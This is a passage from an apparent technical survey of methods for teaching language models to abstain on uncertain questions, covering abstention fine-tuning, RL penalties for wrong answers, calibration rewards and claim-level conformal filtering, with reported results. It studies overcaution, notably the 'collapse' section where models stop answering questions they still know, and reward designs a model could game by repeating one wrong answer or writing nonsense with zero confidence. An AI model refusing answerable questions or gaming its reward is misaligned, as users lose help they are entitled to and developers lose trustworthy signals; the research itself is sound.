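Models trained with either kind of sorting withhold many right answers. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the 7B model abstained on 43% of the questions it had previously got right ten times out of ten. This figure understates the loss, because a question the model got right nine times out of ten counts as unknown.

The table from Asaria and colleagues implies a similar loss. If the trained Llama-3.1-8B is right on the same questions as the original, it withholds about 38 wrong answers and 24 right ones per 100 questions. Those 24 are 43% of the right answers the original would have given. Asaria and colleagues put the ratio of useful to wasted abstentions at about seven to one, but at this coverage it is less than two to one.

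Part of the cause is the mix of training targets. An and colleagues held the training set at 20,000 questions and varied the share that kept an answer as the training target. As that share rose, the models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can't eliminate over-abstention and wrong answers at the same time.

Preference training can shift the balance between answering and abstaining. Cheng and colleagues used DPO to make the model prefer its right answers to "I don't know" on known questions, and prefer "I don't know" to its answers on unknown ones. Right answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3% of all questions, while justified abstentions fell from 46.2% to 38.6%.

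A model may also learn which questions are difficult in general, rather than which ones it can't answer. The two are easy to confuse because models tend to find the same questions hard. Zhang and colleagues gave the training questions to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. In most of their comparisons, its answers varied more on the questions that the smaller models had got wrong. An abstention rule based on general difficulty would perform well on average but fail on common facts that the model doesn't know and obscure ones that it does.

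Training Llama 2 7B on Baichuan2's labels cut its coverage from 35% to 11%, partly because those labels contained more "I don't know" targets. If the model had mainly withheld the answers most likely to be wrong, such a large cut should have clearly lowered the share of wrong answers, but that share only fell from 17% to 16%. This suggests that another model's labels don't reliably identify the questions Llama 2 7B gets wrong, though a fair test would compare them with its own labels at the same coverage.

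### Teaching facts the model did not know

When the recipe replaces the target of an unknown question, it also stops fine-tuning from teaching the model that fact. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied what happens when developers do teach new facts. They classed a fact as unknown if PaLM 2-S, a Google model, never produced it in 170 attempts with varied prompts. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

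The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and learning them made it worse at other questions. A simple linear formula described test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. Suppose half of the training facts are known and half unknown. If the model learns only the known half, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6%. If it learns everything, accuracy drops to 36.4%. Stopping the training early avoids most of the harm, because by then the model has learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones.

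The damage extends to facts that the model knew well. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model answered only 56% of its best-known test questions correctly, compared with 96% when training stopped early. But including facts that the model recalled less reliably gave higher overall accuracy than training only on the best-known facts, 43.6% against 40.5%. Discarding all borderline questions, as An and colleagues do, could therefore lower accuracy on the questions the model still has to answer.

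In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on known facts outside the training set. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts.

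A penalty for moving token probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of the model reduced the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well. Updating only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

To find the cause of the forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts about entities that had either realistic names, such as a fictional city called "Bergadena", or random codes. With realistic names, the model forgot more as the number of new facts grew, but with codes it forgot almost nothing, even after a million facts. This suggests that the model forgets because similar names interfere with each other, not because it runs out of space. It also counts against the idea that the model forgets because fine-tuning rewards answering regardless of knowledge, since fine-tuning on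 either set of facts did that equally.

Learning to guess is a separate problem from forgetting. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work finding that fine-tuned models respond to unknown questions by imitating the replies they learned for unknown training examples. A model trained to give confident answers to those examples will therefore answer other unknown questions confidently, while one trained to reply "I don't know" should abstain. The recipe relies on this second effect. R-Tuning's main version loses part of the benefit because it still trains the model on the correct answer to each question it got wrong.

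### Labels that go stale

The labels describe what the model knew before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change that. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, a "known" label would have become wrong for roughly one in seven of the facts tested. A model trained on such labels would keep answering questions whose answers it no longer knew. It could also withhold an answer it had learned after the developer labelled the fact "unknown".

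Using the model's own answers as targets should limit the problem, because it adds no new facts. The labels could still become out of date after later training, or if reinforcement learning changes the uncertainty signal. A developer who changes the model substantially would need to ask it the training questions again and rebuild the targets.

### Moving the threshold after training

Ordinary abstention fine-tuning also gives the model a fixed level of caution. Tjandra and colleagues had to train nine models to compare nine thresholds. A developer who needs one threshold for trivia and another for medical questions would need two models, or a way to state the threshold in the prompt.

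Refusal tokens avoid the retraining. Neel Jain and colleagues proposed them in *Refusal Tokens* (2024) for several kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests and of questions beyond the model's knowledge. Every training reply starts with a special token that marks it as a refusal or a response. At test time, the developer reads the probability r of the refusal token before the model writes anything else, and makes the model refuse if r is above a chosen cut-off. Each category of refusal can have its own token and cut-off. An and colleagues mention related methods that add a "rejection" token and train the model to shift probability towards it when uncertain.

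If the training labels record whether the model's answer was wrong, and r is well calibrated, then r estimates the chance of an error. The model should abstain when r is above 1 − t. For example, a model with r = 0.15 on a question should answer at t = 0.75, where the cut-off is 0.25, but abstain at t = 0.9, where the cut-off is 0.1. If the labels instead came from a stricter rule, such as ten right answers out of ten, r estimates the chance of failing that rule, and the developer would have to recalibrate r on answers labelled right or wrong.

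Moving the cut-off does little about confident errors. A wrong answer with r = 0.02 gets through at both thresholds.

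## Reinforcement learning that charges for wrong answers

Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" requires a fixed list of questions to abstain on, and the list goes out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this list because the penalty for a wrong answer determines when abstaining earns more reward than answering.

### One group of eight replies

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant. The model writes a group of replies to the same question, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training then makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

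Suppose a model writes eight replies to one question. Three are right, four are wrong and one is "I don't know". A right answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0.

| Reward for an error | Group mean | Right | Wrong | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| −1 | −0.125 | +1.125 | −0.875 | +0.125 |
| −3 | −1.125 | +2.125 | −1.875 | +1.125 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, the abstention has the same advantage as a wrong answer, so training discourages both equally. A penalty of 1 makes the abstention slightly more likely, and a penalty of 3 makes it much more likely. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which reduces the abstention's advantage at a penalty of 3 from +1.125 to about +0.59.

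The abstention's advantage changes sign at a penalty of 0.75. The threshold for that penalty is 0.75/1.75, or 3/7, which is also the share of right answers among the seven attempts. Training on groups therefore applies the threshold rule, using the model's success rate on the question as the estimate of p.

This works only if the model sometimes abstains. If a fifth wrong answer replaces the "I don't know", a penalty of 1 gives the right answers an advantage of +1.25 and the wrong ones −0.75, while a penalty of 3 gives +2.5 and −1.5. The higher penalty doubles the advantages, which only makes the update larger, and dividing by the standard deviation removes that difference too. Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, a group with no abstention does not directly make abstaining more or less likely. A model that abstains in one reply out of a thousand will produce an abstention in fewer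 than 1% of its groups of eight.

### A penalty of one

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The models answered factual questions from the CRAG dataset, with or without retrieved documents. For comparison, a second version of the reward also gave −1 for abstentions, so that only accuracy mattered. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for Llama 3.1 8B.

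| Training | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4 | 48.8 / 43.5 / 7.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 28.9 / 71.1 / 0.0 | 50.7 / 49.3 / 0.0 |
| R-Tuning | 25.8 / 39.5 / 34.7 | 48.4 / 33.1 / 18.5 |
| Reinforcement learning for accuracy | 42.8 / 57.2 / 0.0 | 60.3 / 39.5 / 0.2 |
| TruthRL | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 |

Rewarding only accuracy almost eliminated abstention, as the first row of the group example predicts. Giving abstention a neutral reward lowered accuracy by about 4 points and errors by 20 to 41 points. The model trained this way also chose well when to abstain. On questions without documents, TruthRL abstained 45% of the time and gave 39 right answers and 16 wrong ones per 100 questions. If the accuracy-trained model had abstained at random equally often, it would have given about 24 right answers and 31 wrong ones.

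R-Tuning did worse here than in most of the studies described earlier, but Wei and colleagues used a lenient version. They trained the model to answer "I don't know" only if all 256 of its sampled answers to a question were wrong. If even one was right, they trained it on the correct answer.

Part of the gain with documents came from better answers rather than abstaining. The share of right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%, presumably because the model learned to use the documents better. On questions that almost no method answered correctly, the TruthRL model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the accuracy-trained model was wrong on nearly all of them. The ranking of the methods also held with three different judge models.

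During training, abstention became more common in groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups with at least one right answer. At a penalty of 1, an abstention gets a negative advantage only when right answers outnumber wrong ones. The group of eight above has three right answers, but its abstention gets a small positive advantage. One right answer is therefore not always enough to discourage abstaining, although Wei and colleagues describe it as enough.

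The TruthRL paper also tested labeling the questions that the original model never got right and giving a reward of 1 for abstaining on them. These fixed labels helped the accuracy-only version but lowered TruthRL's net score with documents from 37.2 to 32.7. The paper attributes the drop to the labels becoming outdated as the model learns.

A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at only 50%. With a penalty of 3, the TruthRL model would score −1.6 per 100 questions with documents and −10.2 without them, slightly worse than never answering.

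### A separate model for each penalty

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained models for stricter thresholds by raising the penalty, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate model for each penalty and kept all other settings nearly the same. The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-4B on 2,538 hard competition problems from MATH. The first four columns of results are in per cent.

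| Penalty k | Threshold t | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 50 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 93.3 |
| 2 | 67 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 94.0 |
| 10 | 91 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 95.8 |

Training with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer removed nearly half of the errors and lost fewer than one right answer per 100 problems. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 errors per 100 problems but lost 19 right answers, which is worthwhile only when errors are very harmful. If each error deducts 10 points, the model trained without a penalty scores about −26 per 100 problems, compared with +25 for the model trained with a penalty of 1 and +35 for the model trained with a penalty of 10.

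Training with the penalty used in scoring usually gave the best result, but not by much. For three of the five penalties, the model trained at that penalty had the highest score, and for the other two, a model trained at a neighbouring penalty did slightly better. Mohamadi and colleagues chose each model's final checkpoint using these same problems, so the scores are slightly inflated.

The model trained without a penalty solved 88.5% of all problems, but only 33.6% of those on which the k = 1 model abstained. The k = 10 model abstained on many more problems, and the unpenalised model solved 75.2% of these. Abstaining on them was still correct under the threshold rule, because a 75% chance of being right is well below the 91% required to answer.

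Between 10% and 21% of the answers the grader marked wrong differed from the answer key only in notation, such as a fraction typeset in a different way. At k = 10, a right answer in an unexpected notation loses ten points during training, which teaches the model to withhold answers for a reason unrelated to whether they are correct.

The trade-off was much worse on medical questions. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the model was right half the time.

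- At k = 1 it answered 54% of the questions and was right on 59% of those.
- At k = 2 it answered 21% and was right on 76%.
- At k = 5 it answered 7% and was right on 87%.
- At k = 10 it abstained on 99.6%.

All but the last of these models are more accurate on the questions they answer than their thresholds require, but their scores are low, at about +10, +6 and +2 per 100 questions under their own penalties. The penalty made the model more selective but could not add the medical knowledge that a model of this size lacks.

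The change came from training rather than from the scoring rule in the prompt. Before penalty training, raising the stated penalty for an error from 1 point to 5 moved the same model's abstention rate only from 6.6% to 5.9%. Eleven larger models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were similarly unresponsive on school mathematics problems. On another set of medical questions, none of them ever abstained, even when the prompt set the penalty at 100 points. Several did respond to the penalty on much harder science questions. GPT-4o responded most, abstaining on 5% of these questions with no stated penalty and 21% with a penalty of 100 points.

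To avoid keeping a separate model for each of five penalties, Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model with a penalty that varied from question to question and was stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separate models. A model trained only at the average penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than this one. A model that ignores the stated penalty gets the same average reward as it would under the average penalty, so training can settle on behavior suited to that average without the model learning to use the number in the prompt.

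*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Jiayun Wu and colleagues, 2026) also trains one model to abstain when its confidence is below a threshold t that the user sets. According to Mohamadi and colleagues, the version with a three-level reward and t in the prompt did not adapt to t.

A system can combine separate models by querying the most cautious one first and moving to the next whenever a model abstains. On MATH, going through the models for penalties 10, 5, 2 and 1 in that order gave 88.5% right, 6.9% wrong and 4.6% abstained, with an average of 1.5 queries per problem. The k = 1 model alone gives almost the same result, with a score that differs by only 0.3 points per 100 problems at a penalty of 1.

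### The size of the abstention reward

A developer can also keep the reward for errors at −1 and give a reward of a for abstaining, instead of raising the penalty. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + a)/2. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a penalty of k = (1 + a)/(1 − a). The two versions are interchangeable under standard GRPO, because subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

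In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied *a* for two small models on MedMCQA. The table again shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
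| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

A reward of 0.3 made Qwen3 4B cut its errors by more than half, but made Granite stop answering altogether. Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model being more robust. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 was more accurate before training. With no option to abstain, it was right on 67.5% of the questions, just above the 65% threshold, while Granite was right on only 46.8%. However, the test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

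Wei and colleagues tested three rewards for abstaining (−0.5, 0 and 0.5) on CRAG and concluded that 0 strikes the best balance. Their net score counts each error as −1, which favors answering only when confidence is above 50%, so a reward of 0 should score highest. If each error counts as −3 instead, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores highest, at +3.1 per 100 questions, against −1.6 for a reward of 0 and −23.0 for −0.5. Developers should therefore base the reward on how serious an error is in use, rather than look for a value that is best in general.

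In Jha and colleagues' experiments on MATH, Granite abstained in only 0.03% of its replies before training. At eight replies per question, about one question in 400 would get an abstention. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25, the model was right on 66% of the problems, wrong on 34% and never abstained. Jha and colleagues attribute the absence of abstentions to a lack of exploration.

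To fix this, they first fine-tuned the model on some "I don't know" replies, so that reinforcement learning had abstentions to compare. One version replaced 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know" at random, while the other followed R-Tuning and replaced the answers to questions the model had got wrong. The random version did better, with 35% right, 26% wrong and 39% abstained, compared with 21% right, 34% wrong and 44% abstained for R-Tuning. They report that the R-Tuning labels made the model abstain on about 60% of questions before reinforcement learning began, and that it never recovered.

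Jha and colleagues present the random version as halving the errors while lowering accuracy by 10 points, compared with the untrained model. Compared with the model that learned to solve more problems and never abstained, it gives 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 problems. It scores higher than that model only when the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 3.9, and at those penalties both models score worse than always abstaining. The remedy did bring abstention back, but the resulting model is not the best choice at any penalty.

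### Rewards tied to the model's uncertainty

Unlike a penalty for errors, some rewards give the model direct information about its uncertainty. They compare the confidence it expresses with a separate measure of how likely it is to be right.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, use agreement between samples as that measure. In their method, FiSCoRe, the model writes ten answers to each question and marks each one "sure" or "unsure". A second model groups the answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy. An answer shared by at least five of the ten gets a point if it is marked "sure", and a less common answer gets a point if it is marked "unsure".

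In the earlier example, six of ten samples gave Kalai's birthday as 15 June, three gave 3 July and one gave 1 January. FiSCoRe rewards the six samples for saying "sure" and the other four for saying "unsure". All ten dates are wrong, so this part of the reward trains the model to be confident in the wrong date it gives most often. A model could also earn the full confidence reward by giving the same wrong answer every time. To discourage this, An and Xu add a separate reward for correct answers, so their method still needs an answer key.

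They trained two models on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. FiSCoRe raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on new questions of that type from 48.8% to 59.4%, whereas R-Tuning lowered it to 40.5%. But on their combined measure of answering known questions and abstaining on unknown ones, FiSCoRe scored 74.3 and R-Tuning 79.0. The measure has no category for questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, so FiSCoRe's score doesn't reflect what the model learned.

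Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence as a number q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), pays

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81.

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, so the reward favors accurate confidence. The average reward is then p², which is higher for likelier answers, so the model gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong one.

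That second property depends on the exact formula. Without the point for a correct answer, an honest model's average reward is −p(1 − p). An answer with a 20% chance of being right gets −0.16 and one that is certainly wrong gets 0, so the model would do better to write nonsense and report zero confidence. A logarithmic penalty has the same flaw even with the extra point, because the 20% answer still gets about −0.30. Squared error with the extra point avoids the problem because the penalty can never exceed 1.

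Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the training examples, so the model often had to guess. When tested with both paragraphs present, the RLCR model answered 62.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for accuracy. The RLCR model's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.69, compared with 0.50. On mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

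RLCR improved the ranking less than the calibration. On HotpotQA, the accuracy-trained model's answer token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly higher than that of RLCR's stated confidence, but their calibration error was 0.36. A developer with labelled questions could recalibrate those probabilities without new training.

Most of RLCR's benefit came from the reward, not from the reasoning about uncertainty that the prompt requests. With that reasoning removed at test time, the calibration error was still only 0.09. Adding the same reasoning to the accuracy-trained model lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

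### How each reward treats a caveat

A model trained with RLCR always answers, and any "unsure" in FiSCoRe comes after the answer, so both methods produce hedged answers. The table shows the reward each method gives for the wrong birthday, "15 June", with and without a caveat. For FiSCoRe, it shows only the confidence part of the reward.

| Reward | "15 June" | "15 June" with a caveat | "I don't know" |
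|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| FiSCoRe, at least five samples agree | 1 | 0 | not an option |
| FiSCoRe, fewer than five agree | 0 | 1 | not an option |
| RLCR, confidence 0.9 or 0.2 | −0.81 | −0.04 | not an option |

A penalty for errors is the same whether or not a wrong answer includes a caveat, so it encourages the model to abstain but not to add or drop words of doubt. The same is true of Wu's three-level reward, whatever threshold the user sets.

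This assumes that the grader counts a hedged answer as an answer. Mohamadi and colleagues avoid the issue on MATH by using a program that reads only the boxed final answer. A judge model, however, can mistake a hedged answer for an abstention. If it did so for 30% of hedged wrong answers, a wrong answer with a caveat would lose 2.1 points on average at k = 3, compared with 3 points for one without. Training would then encourage the mixed replies described earlier, which decline and answer at once.

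RLCR rewards caveats. Lowering the stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.2 raises the reward by 0.77 points if the answer is wrong and lowers it by 0.63 if the answer is right. This improves the caveat, but the reader still sees the answer even when it is wrong. FiSCoRe also rewards caveats on answers that vary between samples, but it trains the model to drop them when it repeats the same mistake.

Someone has to apply a threshold to turn these caveats into abstentions. An and Xu count every "unsure" answer as an abstention in their evaluation, so their figures apply to a system that hides such answers. A user who saw the raw replies would see far more errors.

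Mohamadi and colleagues trained an RLCR model on MATH, withheld answers whose stated confidence fell below the threshold for each penalty, and compared the results with those of their own separately trained models. Their model scored 1.5 points more per 100 problems at a penalty of 1, and 18.6 points more at a penalty of 10. At a penalty of 10, both methods answered under 3% of the problems incorrectly, but RLCR answered 42.7% correctly and the separately trained model 62.9%.

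One reason may be that the RLCR model's stated confidences were coarse. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% increased its abstention rate only from 13.2% to 13.3%, so it must almost never have stated a confidence between those values. The comparison did not include recalibrated confidences, which might have made the threshold more accurate.

The reward itself suggests another reason. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and an error 0, and the model answers whenever q is above t. Averaging its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

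½ + ½ × [c − (q − c)²],

and the part in brackets is the RLCR reward. RLCR thus trains one model for every threshold at once, with equal weight on each. Thresholds above 91% make up only 9% of the total, while a model trained at k = 10 concentrates on exactly that region. In exchange, the RLCR model lets the developer change the threshold without retraining.

### When the model stops answering

Any reward that makes abstaining an option can push a model into abstaining on questions it could answer. Granite's 100% abstention is an extreme case. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how this happens in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

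Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5, and abstaining scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 82%. If the model has a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the other half, answering earns an average of +0.45 points on the first half and −3.4 on the second. The best policy is to answer the first half and abstain on the rest. But the model uses the same parameters for all questions, and early in training it separates the two halves poorly. It first learns to make every answer less likely, because that is an easy change and gains an average of about 1.5 points for each question it stops answering.

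A model that has learned to abstain on almost every question has trouble unlearning the habit. If a is the probability that the model answers, the size of each update is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is one half but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001. The model therefore learns almost nothing from the questions it should answer. When all eight replies in a group are abstentions, every reply has an advantage of zero, so the group can't reinforce answering, just as a group with no abstentions can't reinforce abstaining.

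Developers often add a KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards the original as it moves away. Che and colleagues prove that this pull contains the same factor, a(1 − a), so it weakens as the model collapses. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from a negative value towards zero. This looks like improvement on a chart of training progress, so a developer who doesn't also track coverage could miss the collapse.

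The proof assumes that answering everything loses points on average, that the questions share parameters, and that the model can abstain. It also simplifies the model considerably, so Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with trivia questions. They limited the first word of each reply to one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing. The test set contained 500 questions that the model could answer.

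Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge but stopped answering. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from only the hard questions as a control, the median stayed at 1.000, which confirms that training on the hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones.

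A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast but recovered after about 6,000 steps, when its median probability of answering returned to 1.0. So the collapse need not be permanent, but few developers would keep training for that long. Che and colleagues built the training mix so that answering everything would lose points, and they did not test refusals in the model's own words.

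Their first condition fits the other experiments fairly well. In Jha's experiments, Granite abstained on at most 7% of questions when its original accuracy was above the threshold, and on 78% and 100% in the two cases where it was below. Qwen3 4B's accuracy was above all four thresholds, and it never abstained on more than 41% of questions. With TruthRL's penalty of 1, the untrained Llama model had a positive score when given documents, so no collapse would be expected there.

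The condition doesn't make collapse certain. On logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues' model trained at k = 10 abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300, when it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. At k = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle and did not recover.

A very high abstention rate is sometimes appropriate. At k = 10, the medical model needed a 91% chance of being right to justify an answer, and even the more cautious of the other medical models reached only 87%, so near-total abstention was probably close to its best policy. The puzzle model at k = 20 abstained too much. Abstaining on everything earns zero, but the puzzle model trained at k = 10 earned 0.56 points per puzzle when scored at the k = 20 penalty. To tell the two cases apart, a developer can force the model to answer and check whether it is right often enough on some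 identifiable set of questions.

### Repairing the collapse

Changing how training computes advantages does not remove the collapse, and dividing by the standard deviation, a common choice, makes matters worse. If seven of eight replies in a group are abstentions and one is a wrong answer, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. A right answer in its place would get +2.65. Once the model rarely answers, the penalty therefore stops affecting its decisions, and the confidence threshold for answering shifts to 50%. Che and colleagues point out that, at a penalty of 4.5, training would then encourage answers with a 50% to 82% chance of being right, which lose points on average.

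Mohamadi and colleagues restored the intended threshold by leaving out the division, but their puzzle model still collapsed at k = 20. Some developers discard groups in which every reply has the same reward and sample new ones. Che and colleagues show that the collapse then takes fewer training steps, but each step needs more sampled replies. The expected effect of each sampled reply does not change, so the collapse takes the same number of samples overall.

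TIAR, a 2026 method by Pan and colleagues, reweights the advantages. Che and colleagues report that it reduced wrong answers without runaway refusal. But like TruthRL, it used a penalty of 1. At that penalty the threshold is already 50% and the division cannot shift it, so the result is little evidence of how TIAR would perform at stricter thresholds.

In theory, reversing the direction of the KL penalty would keep the model answering at least occasionally. The usual penalty for never answering is bounded, whereas the reversed penalty grows without bound as the probability of answering approaches zero. Che and colleagues mention this only as a mathematical result and recommend a different fix.

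One approach removes abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, and the system withholds low-confidence answers afterwards. The reward resembles RLCR's but gives correctness twice the weight. With RLCR's original weights, a model that reports its true probability p of being right gets an average reward of p², so raising p from 0% to 10% on a very hard question adds only 0.01 points. Doubling the weight on correctness raises that gain to 0.11.

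In a simulation with the two kinds of question above and a strong confidence signal, the best policy answers 46.9% of the questions. The model trained with a penalty answered none, while the one trained to report its confidence answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the best possible score. On real questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's coverage rose during training from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In these runs, a small classifier estimated confidence from the model's activations, so the results don't show that a confidence number written by the model itself would work as well.

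## Removing only the uncertain parts of an answer

Withholding the whole reply suits a question with a single answer, such as Kalai's birthday. But a long reply contains many claims, and one doubtful claim can make a model withhold all the others. Claim-level abstention removes the doubtful claims and keeps the rest.

### A biography of twenty claims

Suppose a model writes a biography of a chemist that contains twenty claims. A developer could filter it in three steps:

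1. Split the text into claims that someone could check one at a time, such as "She was born on 15 June" and "She studied in Leeds".
2. Score each claim, for example by the share of other sampled biographies that also contain it. Suppose eighteen claims score 0.98, a prize scores 0.6 and the birthday scores 0.4.
3. Delete every claim that scores below the threshold, here t = 0.75, and join up the rest.

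The filter deletes the claims about her prize and her birthday. Suppose the prize was real, the birthday was wrong, and one of the eighteen confident claims, about her university, was also wrong. The filter has then removed one error and one true claim, and left one error in the answer. The table applies the usual scoring rule to each claim separately.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
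|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 18 | 2 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Delete two claims | 17 | 1 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Withhold the biography | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the threshold had applied to the whole reply, the model would have withheld the biography. Assuming the scores are accurate probabilities and errors are independent, the chance that all twenty claims are right is 0.98¹⁸ × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%. Deleting the two uncertain claims raises it to 70%, which is still below the threshold of 75%, although each remaining claim is 98% likely to be right. A developer has to decide whether to apply the threshold to each claim or to the whole reply. Applying it to the whole reply is stricter and makes sense when any single error would do serious harm.

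### Deletion with a statistical guarantee

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) sets a stricter cut-off, so that a chosen share of replies contain no false claims. The method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns labelled examples into a guarantee about new cases.

The developer first labels every claim in n replies as true or false. For each reply, the developer notes the highest score of any false claim, because only a cut-off above that score would remove every error. If the developer accepts a failure rate of α, the cut-off is the smallest but (m − 1) of these n numbers, where

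m = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

Suppose nine labelled replies have highest false scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and α = 0.2. Then m = 8, the eighth-lowest score is 0.8, and the filter deletes every claim that scores 0.8 or less. If a new reply comes from the same source as the nine, its highest false score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of them the filter removes every error, so the filtered reply has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claims. This probability is an average over many questions and many possible sets of labelled replies, not a guarantee for any particular reply.

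Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 hand-labelled replies from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by how many of five further samples contained it. On biographies, deleting around half of the claims raised the share of replies with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%. On questions people typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised this share by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics problems, deleting a tenth raised it by a similar amount.

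An empty reply contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini answered HotpotQA questions from retrieved documents, and the filter's target was for 95% of replies to be fully supported. After filtering, 97.2% counted as fully supported, but 89.2% were empty. Only 10.8% contained text, and 8.0% both contained text and were fully supported, so 26% of the replies with text included an unsupported claim. The same calculation gives 37% for Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, where the filter also met its target.

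The problem persists with newer models. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), the same kind of filter emptied 83% of GPT-6 Luna's replies to Natural Questions. Of the replies that kept some text, 89% were fully supported, compared with 65% before filtering. Per 100 questions, fully supported replies fell from 65 to about 15, and flawed ones from 35 to about 2. The filter did better on TriviaQA, where about half of the replies kept some text and 96% of those were fully supported. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that a filtered reply can be true but too vague to answer the question, and that the filters are not robust when the questions change or the retrieved documents include distractors.

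### Training the model to leave claims out

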